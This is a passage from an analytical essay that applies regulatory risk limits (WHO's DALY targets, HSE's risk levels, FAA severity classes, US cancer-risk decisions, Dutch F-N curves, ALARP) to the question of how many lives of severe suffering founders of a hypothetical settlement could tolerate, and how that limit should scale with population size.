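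In WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality*, the tolerable burden of disease is one millionth of a DALY per person per year. Havelaar and Melse (2003) studied this approach for WHO and the Dutch environment ministry in *Quantifying public health risk in the WHO Guidelines for Drinking-Water Quality*. In the current edition, which Water Online (2026) reported in June, the targets for microbes still start from a fixed tolerable burden.

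WHO's *Microbial aspects*, a chapter of that edition, describes how to derive a standard for treating water from the limit on the burden of disease. Analysts estimate how many germs people swallow and how likely that dose is to infect them. They then convert infections into a burden of disease, using data on how many infected people fall ill, how badly and for how long. Norovirus usually causes mild symptoms that rarely last more than three days, whereas rotavirus can put children in hospital or kill them. Each case of norovirus therefore adds less to the burden, so the same limit allows more cases of norovirus than of rotavirus.

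A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a limit of a millionth of a DALY per person per year allows each person to lose about 32 seconds of healthy life a year, or 42 minutes over 80 years. This is an average, so the limit would also allow one person in a million to lose a whole year of healthy life each year while nobody else lost anything.

In the settlement, the same limit would allow ten DALYs a year, or 800 over 80 years. A settler who spent all 80 years in a state with a weight of 1 would account for 80 DALYs, so ten such settlers would reach the limit. That is one life in a million, the rate the founders started with. The rates match because, when a life is as bad as the scale permits from beginning to end, a millionth of the population's life-years is the same as a millionth of its lives.

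The match depends on how the harm is distributed. If each case of severe suffering lasted ten years instead of 80, the limit would allow 80 cases. If every settler lost 32 seconds a year to stomach upsets, the upsets alone would use up the limit, leaving no room for severe suffering. A DALY limit treats those upsets and the ten ruined lives as equally bad, which many suffering-focused people would reject. So the founders can't derive a rate of severe suffering from a DALY limit unless they also specify how the burden is distributed.

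DALYs allow a rough comparison between the regulators. If a fatal accident takes away 40 years of life on average, HSE's negligible level of one death per million people per year amounts to 40 DALYs, forty times WHO's limit for drinking water. British inspectors would normally leave a risk at that level alone.

### Where the scale stops

Disability weights cannot go above 1, so a year in a state that the sufferer considers worse than death counts for no more than a year lost to death. Imagine a settler who falls into constant agony, with a weight of 1, at 30 and would otherwise have lived to 80. If she dies at 40, her ten years of agony and 40 lost years add up to 50 DALYs. If doctors keep her alive in the same agony until she is 80, the total is still 50 DALYs, even though she suffers for 40 more years.

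This is a serious defect for the founders' purpose. All severe suffering puts a life's worth in doubt, so the worst cases lie at the top of the scale or beyond it, where they all get the same weight. Extending the scale would tighten the limit. If the worst states had a weight of 2, a life spent entirely in one would count as 160 DALYs, and WHO's limit would allow five such lives among ten million settlers. With a weight of 10, it would allow one. The weight matters as much as the limit, and someone who thinks no finite weight is large enough won't accept any number of DALYs in place of a count of lives.

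### A ladder of harms

Aviation regulators sort harms into classes and require the worse ones to be rarer, rather than adding mild and severe harms together. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, sets no limit on failures that merely inconvenience passengers. The other classes have approximate limits, which become a hundred times stricter with each step up in severity.

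| Class of failure | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in a billion |

Other engineers work in a similar way. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects such limits, lists a target for car brake failures that is ten times stricter than the one for headlight failures. It also gives European reliability targets for buildings, which correspond to a yearly failure probability of about one in 74,000 for a farm store and one in 10 million for a concert hall.

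The founders could set a separate limit for each level of suffering and count whole lives at each level. For illustration, they might allow one life in 10,000 to contain lasting severe pain while remaining clearly worth living, one in a million to contain suffering that puts the life's value in doubt, and one in 100 million to be worse than death throughout. Among ten million settlers, that would mean 1,000 lives at the first level, ten at the second and roughly a one-in-ten chance of a single life at the third. The founders would not have to decide how many stomach upsets equal one case of agony. Separate limits also reduce the problem of the sharp edge, because a life that the founders lift just above one threshold still counts at the next, milder level.

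Aviation can't provide the figures, though, because its top two severity levels differ mainly in how many people die. A concert hall also has a stricter target than a farm store because more people are inside. Neither scale has a level for a fate worse than death, so the founders would have to decide how much rarer such lives should be.

The FAA also does not rely on probabilities alone. It requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. It adds that its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. A settlement that followed this approach would need, in addition to its permitted rates, a rule that no single mistake, such as one contaminated medicine, could ruin a life.

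The ladder suits the founders best of the three methods because it counts lives, as a suffering rate must, and distinguishes degrees of suffering. The calculations below use only its middle rung, severe suffering, and treat one case as equal to one death to make the regulators' figures comparable.

### From a year to a lifetime

Suppose a person faces the same chance of harm, $p$, every year. The chance of escaping it in one year is $1-p$, and the chance of escaping it for $n$ years in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of suffering the harm at some point is what remains:

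$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

HSE's negligible level of risk, a 1 in a million chance of death a year, adds up to about 1 in 12,500 over 80 years. Its limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, adds up to 3.9 per cent over 40 working years, or about one worker in 25. Multiplying the yearly chance by the number of years gives nearly the same answer for small risks but overstates the total for large ones. The weekend rock climber in HSE's example, with a risk of 1 in 100 a year, would have a 33 per cent chance of dying over 40 years, not the 40 per cent that multiplication gives.

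Real risks are rarely the same every year. HSE noted that low doses of radiation at work add almost nothing to a worker's risk of death for the first 10 to 20 years, and that the risk then builds to a peak 10 to 20 years after the exposure ends. To compare it with the risk of accidents, HSE spread the total evenly over the years of exposure. This averaging works for counting deaths, but for severe suffering it would hide the age at which the suffering begins, which affects how long it can last. Severe suffering may last 60 years if it begins at 20, but only five if it begins at 75. Two populations with the same suffering rate could therefore contain very different amounts of suffering.

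Unlike death, suffering can also stop and return, so an annual figure could mean either the share of people who start to suffer during the year or the share who are suffering at a given moment. Suppose ten of the ten million settlers are suffering severely at any one time. If the same ten suffer from birth to death, the suffering rate is one in a million. If each case lasts a year and someone new then starts to suffer, 800 settlers suffer severely over 80 years and the rate is 80 in a million. The total amount of suffering is the same either way. To say which rate applies, the founders would have to decide whether one terrible year is enough to put the value of a whole life in doubt.

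A lifetime limit of one life in a million is demanding because each settler's average chance of falling into severe suffering would have to be about 1 in 80 million a year, an eighth of HSE's figure for being killed by lightning.

Figures per hour are even easier to misread. Aviation's strictest limit is one in a billion per hour, which sounds far stricter than one in a million. Over an 80-year life, or about 700,000 hours, it adds up to a risk of about 1 in 1,400. Applied to every hour of the settlers' lives, it would allow about 7,000 cases of severe suffering.

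### From one source to everything in a life

HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to any single large plant, and its negligible level applies to the risk of dying from "some particular cause". HSE adds up the risks within one plant. For people near a nuclear station, it combined the risks from normal operation and from accidents, and found that most of them would be at or near 1 in a million a year. But it did not add the risks from other plants, roads or disease. It described each cause of death as one contributor to a person's overall risk. By HSE's figures, a British man of 20 faced the equivalent of about 900 causes at 1 in a million each.

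A regulator can work this way because it is responsible for only part of a person's life, whereas the founders' decision creates the whole life, including every disease, accident, assault and bereavement. The next table shows four ways to apply "one in a million" to the settlement. It assumes 80-year lives and, where there are 100 sources, that they are independent.

| Meaning of "one in a million" | Lifetime risk for each settler | Expected cases among ten million |
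|---|---|---|
| Per life, from all sources together | 1 in a million | 10 |
| Per year, from all sources together | 1 in 12,500 | 800 |
| Per life, from each of 100 sources | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Per year, from each of 100 sources | 1 in 125 | 80,000 |

The last row is closest to how HSE uses the figure. A hundred risks, each low enough for inspectors to leave alone, would together ruin nearly one life in a hundred. HSE's duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable might keep the actual toll lower, but the negligible level does not limit the total.

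Splitting a risk into small enough pieces can make any total look harmless. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay about whether people may ignore tiny probabilities, describes a driver who decides whether to wear a seatbelt one mile at a time. The driver never wears it because the risk on each mile is so small, although the risk over a lifetime is substantial. The essay puts the chance of death at one in a million per 500 miles and about 1 in 100 over a lifetime. Those figures don't fit together well, since a driver would have to cover five million miles to reach the lifetime risk. But the argument depends on the lifetime figure, which is close to the essay's estimate that 1.3 per cent of Americans die in traffic collisions. The essay recommends adding up the risk first and then adopting a policy for the total.

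Aviation did this from the beginning. When British officials set standards for Concorde in the 1960s, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that all the systems of a new aircraft together should cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every system at once, which they thought impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, one in a billion per flight hour. The bottom row of the FAA's ladder comes from this limit. The older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, says that the figure of 100 is "assumed, arbitrarily".

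If the founders followed this method, they would start with a limit of severe suffering in one life in a million and divide it among the sources. With 100 sources, each could cause it in only 1 life in 100 million, or about 1 in 8 billion a year. HSE's negligible level is 8,000 times higher.

The founders could manipulate the number of sources. If they counted cancer as one source, it would get a hundredth of the allowance, but if they listed 30 kinds of cancer separately, cancer would get a much larger share. If they set the total first, how they count sources can't change the overall rate, although it can still change where they direct their efforts. If they instead set a limit for each source and left the total open, they could raise the permitted rate by listing more sources.

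WHO's limit has the same gap, because it covers only drinking water. WHO notes that germs from human and animal waste also reach people through food, hands and utensils. *Human health impact of chemical contaminants in drinking water* (2016), a report from the Dutch water research institute KWR, puts the total loss of health from disease in the Netherlands at 273,000 DALYs per million people per year, while WHO's limit is one. A limit on one source can therefore be extremely strict while nearly all the ill health in a country comes from other sources.

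Sources of suffering can also overlap. A settler in constant pain may lose a job, fall into poverty and become a victim of violence, and adding up the sources would then count that person several times. The total is too high whenever someone suffers from more than one source, though the people counted more than once are probably among the worst off.

### How present human life compares

Vance's American figures allow a rough comparison with current lives. Vance estimates that a child born in the United States has an 8.5 per cent chance of developing "high-impact" chronic pain, which interferes with daily life and typically makes work impossible, and a 1.6 per cent chance of dying by suicide. Vance concludes that at least 25 per cent of children will suffer "something truly horrific".

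The suicide figure has the clearest basis. Vance's notes, which cite the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), record about 49,316 suicides among 3.1 million deaths in 2023, which comes to 1.6 per cent. This is the share of current deaths that are suicides. It equals a newborn's lifetime chance of suicide only if rates hold steady, and Vance reports that the share has stayed near 1.6 per cent for decades.

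It is still an imperfect measure of severe suffering. Some people kill themselves in a crisis that would have passed, and many people who suffer terribly never do. Vance also cites estimates that 12.8 million Americans seriously considered suicide in 2023 and 1.5 million attempted it and survived. But a person who dies by suicide has usually come to doubt that living on is worthwhile, so the figure is closer to Magnusson's criterion than anything else on the list.

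Vance presents the figure for chronic pain, also taken from the CDC, as the chance of developing such pain during a lifetime, but it may be the share of people who have it now. In the notes, Vance adds up how many people per 100,000 currently have multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and similar illnesses, and presents the total, 1.5 per cent, as a lifetime chance. If the pain figure also covers only current sufferers, the share of people who have such pain at some point in their lives must be higher. But much of this pain would not meet Magnusson's criterion, which is stricter than Vance's.

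The figure of 25 per cent is weaker, because Vance gives no calculation for the cut from 81.2 per cent. Four of the 12 items in that total, worth 20.5 points, are harms that the child inflicts on others. For two of these, partner violence and child abuse, Vance found no data on offenders and assumed there were half as many offenders as victims. Including the four items also counts the same events twice, since the list already includes the victims. A settlement's founders would make the same mistake if they counted both murdered settlers and their murderers as suffering.

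Without those four items, the sum is 60.7 per cent, which would be the share of children who suffer at least one of the harms only if nobody suffered two. If the eight remaining harms were independent, the share would be about 49 per cent. With as much overlap as possible, it would still be about 30 per cent, because severe violence by a partner alone affects 29 per cent. Vance's estimate is therefore lower than the list implies, as long as everyone who suffers severe violence by a partner has suffered something truly horrific.

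That is doubtful, since the category ranges from being hit with a fist or hurt by hair-pulling to being burned, choked or threatened with a knife or gun. If the founders left it out, the other seven harms would affect between 13 and 32 per cent of children, depending on how much they overlap. Vance would consider adding to the list, and calls ageing a "true horror" that awaits everyone who doesn't die young. Counting ageing would push the rate close to 100 per cent.

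Despite these problems, American rates of severe suffering are clearly far above one in a million. In a settlement of ten million people with those rates, about 160,000 would die by suicide, 850,000 would have high-impact chronic pain and 2.5 million would have suffered something on Vance's list. The founders' limit would allow ten cases of severe suffering. The suicide rate is 16,000 times that limit, the rate of high-impact pain 85,000 times, and Vance's overall estimate 250,000 times.

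A narrower definition would shrink these ratios, but the rates would still exceed the limit. If the chance of a life not worth having, which Magnusson calls "extremely low", were 1 in 10,000, it would still be a hundred times the founders' limit. At one in a million, only about 340 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would have lives that contained severe suffering. By Vance's figures, 48 Americans in a million have Huntington's disease, an inherited, fatal brain disease. If the founders counted every case as severe suffering, this one rare illness would put the rate at 48 times their limit.

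Even the loosest limit in the table above, 1 in 125, is only half the American suicide rate, so no version of "one in a million" would allow the founders to reproduce human life as Americans now live it. If they set their limit as HSE set the limit for workers, by looking at what people already put up with, it would be one per cent or more. To meet a limit of one in a million, the settlement's people would have to be far better protected from suffering than any human population has ever been.

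## Fitting the limit to the size of the population

A limit of one life in a million would allow about ten lives of severe suffering in a settlement of ten million people. If other founders copied the settlement until ten billion people lived in such places, the same limit would allow 10,000. Some growth-oriented thinkers imagine far larger futures. Among a million billion people (10¹⁵), the limit would allow a billion victims, about an eighth of the number of people alive today. Each person's chance of a terrible life would be the same in all three cases, which leaves open whether the limit should be the same too. Regulators have had to answer a smaller version of this question, because some hazards reach a few thousand people and others reach a whole country.

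### One risk, different numbers of victims

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. With 1,000 of these cars on the road, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year. With ten million, it is 100 a year, which may well cause public anger even though the risk to each driver is the same.

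Rosenthal, Gray and Graham (1992), in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, make the same point about cancer. A lifetime risk of one in a million adds an expected 200 cancers among 200 million people but 0.002 among 2,000. They conclude that standards should become stricter as the number of people at risk grows, and they think standards already follow this pattern in practice.

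David Doniger, a lawyer for an American environmental group, disagreed in an interview. He said people should not get less protection because they belong to a small group, and compared the issue to housing discrimination, where the law protects individuals whatever the size of their group. A child in a small settlement with a looser limit could make the same complaint, since she would face a higher risk of a terrible life only because she had fewer neighbours.

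The law professor Matthew Adler takes the opposite side in *Against 'Individual Risk'* (2005). He argues that regulators should base their choices on population risk, or on another measure that depends on the number of people exposed, rather than on the danger to one particular person.

Dutch engineers set one limit on individual risk, so that nobody carries a disproportionate share of the danger, and another on the risk to society as a whole. Where the two limits differ, the engineers can apply the stricter one. This resolves Doniger's complaint, as long as the individual limit is low enough to protect people in small groups.

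### What American agencies did

The best evidence on whether regulators tighten their limits as more people are exposed is the review of 132 federal cancer decisions that Kelly cited. In *Cancer risk management* (1987), Travis, Richter and colleagues collected the estimates that officials had when they decided whether to regulate a carcinogen. They looked for the lifetime risk of the most exposed person, the number of people exposed and the expected number of extra cancers. They accepted the estimates as given, although agencies' methods tend to overstate risk. The estimate for the sweetener saccharin was 1,200 deaths a year, but the FDA itself said the true number could be anywhere from zero to 1,200.

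Agencies always acted on risks above one level and never acted on risks below a second, lower level. Both levels changed as the expected number of cancers rose.

| Lifetime risk of the most exposed person | Few cancers expected | Whole US population exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | about 4 in 1,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

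Between the boundaries, the decision depended mainly on cost. Agencies regulated if saving a life would cost less than about $2 million and otherwise left the risk alone, though this finding is based on only 23 chemicals.

When officials chose not to regulate a high individual risk, they usually explained that it would cause very few cancers. EPA, for example, declined to regulate radioactive emissions from plants that made elemental phosphorus, even though the most exposed person had a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,000. EPA admitted that this risk "might well have led to a decision to regulate" if it had been the only criterion. But it expected the emissions to cause only a small fraction of one death a year, and it also considered cost. According to the National Research Council's *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* (2004), regulators accepted even higher risks, about 3 in 1,000,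 near zinc-oxide plants and lead smelters.

The pattern has weaknesses as a guide because it comes mostly from one administration. Only six of the decisions behind the boundaries date from before 1980, and all the decisions below the lower boundary came after 1983. Before 1980, officials generally treated a risk of one in a million as negligible however many people were exposed. The looser limit for small groups was therefore recent, and it may partly reflect the Reagan administration's wish to regulate less.

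The figures for expected cancers are also rough. In almost a third of cases, agencies had multiplied the most exposed person's risk by the number of people exposed, which overstates the total because most people are exposed to less.

Later practice was less consistent. In 1995 Sadowitz and Graham found no coherent approach to the cancer risks that American rules leave in place. The number of people at risk was one of many considerations, including the strength of the evidence, public concern and the cost of control. They also describe radon, which is hard to fit into the pattern. This radioactive gas seeps into homes across the country, yet EPA recommended action only at a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100.

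### Milvy's formula and a square root

A year before the review appeared, Milvy (1986), in *A General Guideline for Management of Risk from Carcinogens*, proposed tying the limit directly to population size. Milvy's formula gives the acceptable lifetime risk, $R_L$, as a function of the total number of people exposed, so a carcinogen that reaches more people has to meet a lower limit. Milvy fitted the formula to data on risks and to the levels that cancer risk assessors already widely accepted, rather than deriving it from a moral principle.

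Travis and colleagues partly disagreed. In the 58 cases where they had both the individual risk and the number of people exposed, which ranged from 9,700 to 230 million, they found no strong correlation between the number exposed and the likelihood of regulation. The pattern in the table above appeared only when they used the expected number of cancers instead. The two measures can differ greatly, because a chemical that reaches 100 million people in tiny doses may cause fewer cancers than one that reaches 10,000 people in large doses.

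Both sides also contributed chapters to *De Minimis Risk*, a book on negligible risk. Its editor, Whipple (1987), reports that both chapters found that agencies usually regulated a lifetime risk above 1 in a million if it fell on the whole population of the United States. For small populations, the dividing line was typically about 1 in 10,000.

The disagreement matters less for a settlement than for a chemical. A suffering rate is an average over everyone, so the number of victims is the rate multiplied by the population. The founders can therefore turn a limit that depends on the number of victims into one that depends on the number of settlers.

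In the 1987 data, the limit ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, a factor of 100. If the first figure belongs to the smallest population in the sample and the second to the largest, which is about 24,000 times bigger, then the limit would fall roughly with the square root of the population. This is a loose reading, because the review did not fit a curve to population size and found no strong correlation with it.

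A proposal that Rosenthal and colleagues describe leads to the square root more directly. Some risk analysts suggested multiplying the highest individual risk by the expected number of cancers and rejecting any hazard for which the product exceeds, say, 1 in 10,000. Suppose that $N$ people all face the same lifetime risk $r$, so that the expected number of cases is $rN$. The rule then requires

$$r \times rN \le \frac{1}{10{,}000}, \quad\text{so}\quad r \le \frac{0.01}{\sqrt{N}}$$

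The limit is 1 in 10,000 for a population of 10,000 and about 1 in 1.5 million for a population of 230 million. These figures are very close to the two ends of the pattern in the 1987 review. Rosenthal and colleagues call the proposal "mathematically arbitrary" but think it has intuitive appeal because it accounts for both kinds of risk.

For ten million settlers, the formula gives a limit of about 3.2 in a million, or 32 lives of severe suffering. The founders' figure of ten is stricter than the formula requires. The formula is stricter than one in a million only for populations above 100 million.

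### Accidents that kill many people at once

Engineers who deal with explosions and floods have their own way of making limits depend on numbers. An F-N curve is a graph of how often accidents that kill $N$ or more people may happen. The regulator draws a line on the graph, and the curve for a particular plant should stay below it. TU Delft gives the general form of the line:

$$P(N \ge n) \le \frac{C}{n^{\alpha}}$$

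$C$ is the highest permitted yearly probability of an accident that kills at least one person, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the line falls. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer if $\alpha$ is 1, and a hundred times rarer if $\alpha$ is 2.

The Dutch criterion for a hazardous installation sets $C$ at 1 in 1,000 and $\alpha$ at 2, so the permitted probability falls with the square of the number of deaths. The annual probability may be at most 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten or more people, and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100 or more. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues explain in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that officials first set the criterion for stations selling liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to all major hazardous sites. The criterion is a reference value, not a legal limit, and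 local authorities may let a plant exceed it if they can give good reasons.

Britain's criterion is a single point. In 2001 HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. At 50 deaths, the Dutch line is 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter. But the two have different roles, since a British operator below the intolerable level must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

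The permitted probability of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths, partly because the public reacts more strongly to a thousand deaths in one explosion than to a thousand separate deaths on the roads. The mathematics comes from an older Dutch proposal for a national limit, which adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths a year and caps the total. If one plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100, both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. For a rare accident with probability $p$ that kills $n$ people, the standard deviation is about $n\sqrt{p}$, so $p$ has to fall in proportion to $1/n^2$ to keep it constant as $n$ grows.

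Critics have objected that such lines do not follow from the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Jonkman and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to link the lines to that theory, but defend them as practical tools.

F-N curves count deaths in a single event. If a plant killed one person in each of 50 separate accidents, none of those deaths would count towards the British criterion. The ten victims in the settlement may likewise live decades apart and suffer from unrelated causes, so the founders can't use the Dutch or British criterion to decide how many lives of severe suffering to allow.

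The curves do apply to a disaster that ruins many lives at once, such as a tyranny or a contaminated water supply. Suppose a second settlement has a one-in-a-million chance of a tyrant taking power and tormenting all ten million people, and nobody will suffer severely otherwise. Each settler's risk and the expected number of victims, ten, are the same as in the first settlement. But the Dutch line, extended to ten million victims, would allow a probability of only 1 in 10¹⁷ a year. Founders as averse to disasters as the Dutch engineers would need a separate and far stricter limit for causes that could strike everyone.

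A case from moral philosophy supports a separate limit. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) imagines a commuter whose chance of hitting a pedestrian is small enough to ignore. Someone then fits the car with a device that will set off the world's nuclear warheads if the car hits anyone. The chance of a collision is unchanged, so a cut-off based only on probability treats the two drives alike, yet the commuter should probably stay at home.

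### Ten billion lives and a million billion

For scattered victims, the founders could copy at least three ways of accounting for population size. New Jersey's 1984 drinking-water law fixed a rate, allowing a carcinogen to cause cancer in no more than one in a million people who drank the water for a lifetime, regardless of how many people drank it. When EPA regulated benzene, it considered a fixed count, under which fewer than one cancer a year would be acceptable. The risk analysts proposed limiting the product of individual risk and expected cases, which makes the allowed individual risk inversely proportional to the square root of the population.

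The table extends these rules to populations much larger than any regulator has considered. All three start at one life in a million among ten billion people so that they are easy to compare.

| Rule | Limit for 10 billion people | Victims | Limit for 10¹⁵ people | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 1 in a million | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 billion |
| Fixed count | 1 in a million | 10,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 10,000 |
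| Square root of population | 1 in a million | 10,000 | 1 in 320 million | 3.2 million |

The last figure depends on the starting point. If the limit is one in a million for the US population of 230 million used in the 1987 review, the square root rule allows about 480,000 victims among 10¹⁵ people. The formula with the product of 1 in 10,000 allows about 320,000. So the rule gives about a million victims, to within a factor of three.

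All the square root figures extrapolate far beyond the data. The largest population in the 1987 review was 230 million, and 10¹⁵ is more than four million times as many. The reason for the pattern may not hold at that scale either. Agencies were lenient about small groups because they expected less than one death a year, too few to justify the cost of a regulation. In a population of billions, even a very low rate gives thousands of victims, so the toll would not be trivial.

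The case for a fixed rate is that a larger population multiplies the good lives as well as the bad ones. An example from Adler shows why this might matter. A polluting process saves $70 million a year and is expected to kill ten people, a loss an economist might value at $60 million. On a moral view that gives people a strong right not to be put in danger, the process is wrong because its benefit is only slightly larger than its harm. If the risk were a hundred times lower with the same saving, the process might be permissible. If the saving were also a hundred times smaller, it would be wrong again, although the risk to each person would be tiny. Adler concludes that whether a risk is permissible depends on how the benefit compares with the harm, and can't be determined from the size of the risk alone.

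If 10,000 victims are tolerable for the sake of ten billion lives, multiplying both numbers by 100,000 does not change the comparison. Someone who has settled on a trade-off ratio (the number of good lives that balance one life of severe suffering) therefore has no reason to tighten the limit as the population grows.

This argument fails for anyone who does not count additional happy lives as a benefit. They see the harm grow from 10,000 ruined lives to a billion with nothing to offset it, so a fixed count comes closer to their view. But a fixed count requires an extremely low rate of suffering in a large population. A limit of 1 in 100 billion would allow about one life of severe suffering among all the people ever born, usually estimated at a little over 100 billion. The count of 10,000 is also arbitrary, because it depends on the population the table starts with. If the table had started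 with the settlement of ten million, the fixed count would have been ten.

The square root rule lies between these positions. When the population grows 100,000 times larger, the rule allows about 300 times as many victims. A growth-oriented party would find it too strict in the long run and a suffering-focused party would find it too lax, so it may be useful as a compromise. It has no better justification, since neither party's reasons lead to a square root.

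### A limit made for the far future

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derives a limit on the acceptable risk of extinction from each of three obligations to later generations, which concern fairness, unfinished business and keeping options open. All the limits are at or below 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

Tonn's method is a useful precedent. It bases the limit on what the present generation owes to later ones, so, unlike HSE's method, it doesn't require existing risks for comparison.

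The number itself is much harder to borrow. Extinction is a single event that would affect everyone, like the tyranny in the second settlement, and limits on such events quickly become very strict as the number of people affected grows. Extending the Dutch line to an accident that killed all eight billion people alive today would give a maximum yearly probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³, which is even lower than Tonn's figure.

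A limit of 10⁻²⁰ on scattered suffering would amount to zero, because in a population of 10¹⁵ it would permit only a 1 in 100,000 chance that even one person suffered severely. No parents could meet that standard for a child. If everyone applied it to every birth, people would stop having children and humanity would die out, which is the outcome Tonn's limit is meant to prevent.

### Splitting a population

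A limit that depends on population size gives founders a reason to divide the population. Suppose someone wants to create 10¹⁵ people under the square root rule. If they create one population, it may include about 3.2 million lives of severe suffering. If they create 100,000 separate populations of ten billion, each may include 10,000 such lives, or a billion in total. The division makes nobody better off, but it permits more than 300 times as many lives of severe suffering.

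Under these two rules, splitting the population into smaller settlements allows even more victims. If the same 10¹⁵ people lived in settlements of ten million, the square root rule would allow about 32 billion victims in total, and a fixed count of 10,000 per settlement would allow a trillion, or one life in a thousand. Splitting doesn't change the total allowed under a fixed rate, although founders can still lower the rate of suffering, like any average, by adding happy settlers.

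Regulators have the same problem. Rosenthal and colleagues give the example of 250 abandoned waste sites, each expected to cause 0.8 cancers a year. An official who looks at one site at a time may find each acceptable, but the public might not accept the total of 200 cancers a year. At the 1985 workshop that led to Whipple's collection, Joshua Menkes and Scott Frey worried that many small risks could add up like this.

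Philosophers have found a similar fault in rules that ignore small probabilities. Barrington describes two commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles. Each has a duty not to kill civilians but may ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray. If Boris's goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it, so he may not test it. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 or 101 people in it. Each building has a 0.002 chance of being hit, which is below the threshold, so she may go ahead. If the danger were spread across enough buildings, she could ignore it however large it was. Adler makes the related point that regulators can badly misjudge a policy if they disregard many outcomes that are individually unlikely but likely enough when taken together.

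One reply is to lower the threshold as the number of possibilities grows. Barrington rejects this with the case of a third commander, Morris, who may test his missile because its chance of going astray is slightly less than 0.003. Someone then offers Morris a prize for a successful test, drawn from a great many possible prizes, each so unlikely that he would have to ignore it. If he lowers the threshold far enough to take the prizes into account, he must also count the danger to civilians, so the test becomes forbidden because of an offer that only made it more attractive.

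A rule that tightened each settlement's limit whenever the number of settlements rose would have the same defect. If someone founded a distant settlement where nobody could ever suffer, the limit for every other settlement would become stricter, although the total number of victims had not changed.

Barrington suggests a better approach, in which an agent considers the probability that the whole act will violate a duty, rules out any act for which this is too high, and chooses the best of the rest. In the missile case, Boris and Doris both face a total probability of 0.004, and neither may fire. Applied to populations, this means that a founder who creates 100,000 settlements has to count the victims in all of them together. The approach also suits a tolerable suffering rate because it sets a ceiling without requiring anyone to ignore whatever lies below it. Adler and Barrington attack thresholds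 most for requiring this.

But the approach works only if one founder makes the whole decision. If 100,000 independent founders each create ten billion people, each separate act stays within the limit, but the total is again a billion victims.

The Dutch proposal for a national limit deals with this by setting the total first. TU Delft shows how officials can then share it among $N_a$ independent sites. Each site gets its own F-N line, with a constant of

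$$C = \left(\frac{100\,\beta}{k\sqrt{N_a}}\right)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of standard deviations in the national limit, and $\beta$ is a factor that is larger for risks people choose and benefit from. With $k = 3$, $\beta = 0.03$ and 1,000 sites, $C$ is 1 in 1,000, the figure in the Dutch criterion for hazardous installations. If the number of sites rises to 4,000, $C$ falls to a quarter of that for each site. Operators then gain nothing by splitting one plant into four, because the national limit stays the same. But this method has the same defect as in Morris's case, because even a perfectly safe new site would count towards $N_a$ and tighten the rules for all the others. Officials could avoid that by giving each site a share of the national limit that reflects the danger it poses.

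Somebody also has to decide which deaths to count together. Jonkman and colleagues note that officials could add up flood deaths for a city, a province, a country or a dike ring, the area that one set of dikes protects. The Dutch were inclined to use the dike ring, partly because their existing standards did. But one flood can affect several rings. In 1953 the sea broke through in about 140 places across about ten of today's rings.

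For created populations, the boundary also has to cover time. A settlement of ten million people who each live for 80 years would contain ten billion lives over 80,000 years. If the founders adopt a fixed limit of ten victims, they have to say whether it applies to the first generation or to all 1,000. If it applies to all 1,000, every generation has to meet a limit of one in a billion. If each generation gets its own limit of ten, the founders have divided the population by generation.

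The founders could reduce the damage by combining two rules, as Dutch regulators do. One rule limits every population, however small, to one life in a million, and the other sets a stricter limit for large populations according to their size. Someone who split 10¹⁵ people into settlements of ten million could then raise the number of victims to a billion at most. Keeping it near three million would require an authority that could count all the settlements together and refuse permission for the next one.

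## Reducing the rate below the limit, and the option of creating no one

Suppose the founders of the settlement choose a limit of one life in a million and expect to meet it exactly, with ten lives of severe suffering among ten million. A British factory owner who had just met a risk limit would still have a legal duty to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If the founders accept the same duty, they have to look for ways to prevent the ten remaining cases, and the surest way is not to found the settlement.

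### How the ALARP test works

The test comes from a lawsuit over a mining accident. *Reasonably Practicable*, a guide to case law on the website of Barbados's labour department, describes how part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which replied that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. According to CASCAIDr's summary of the case (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable".

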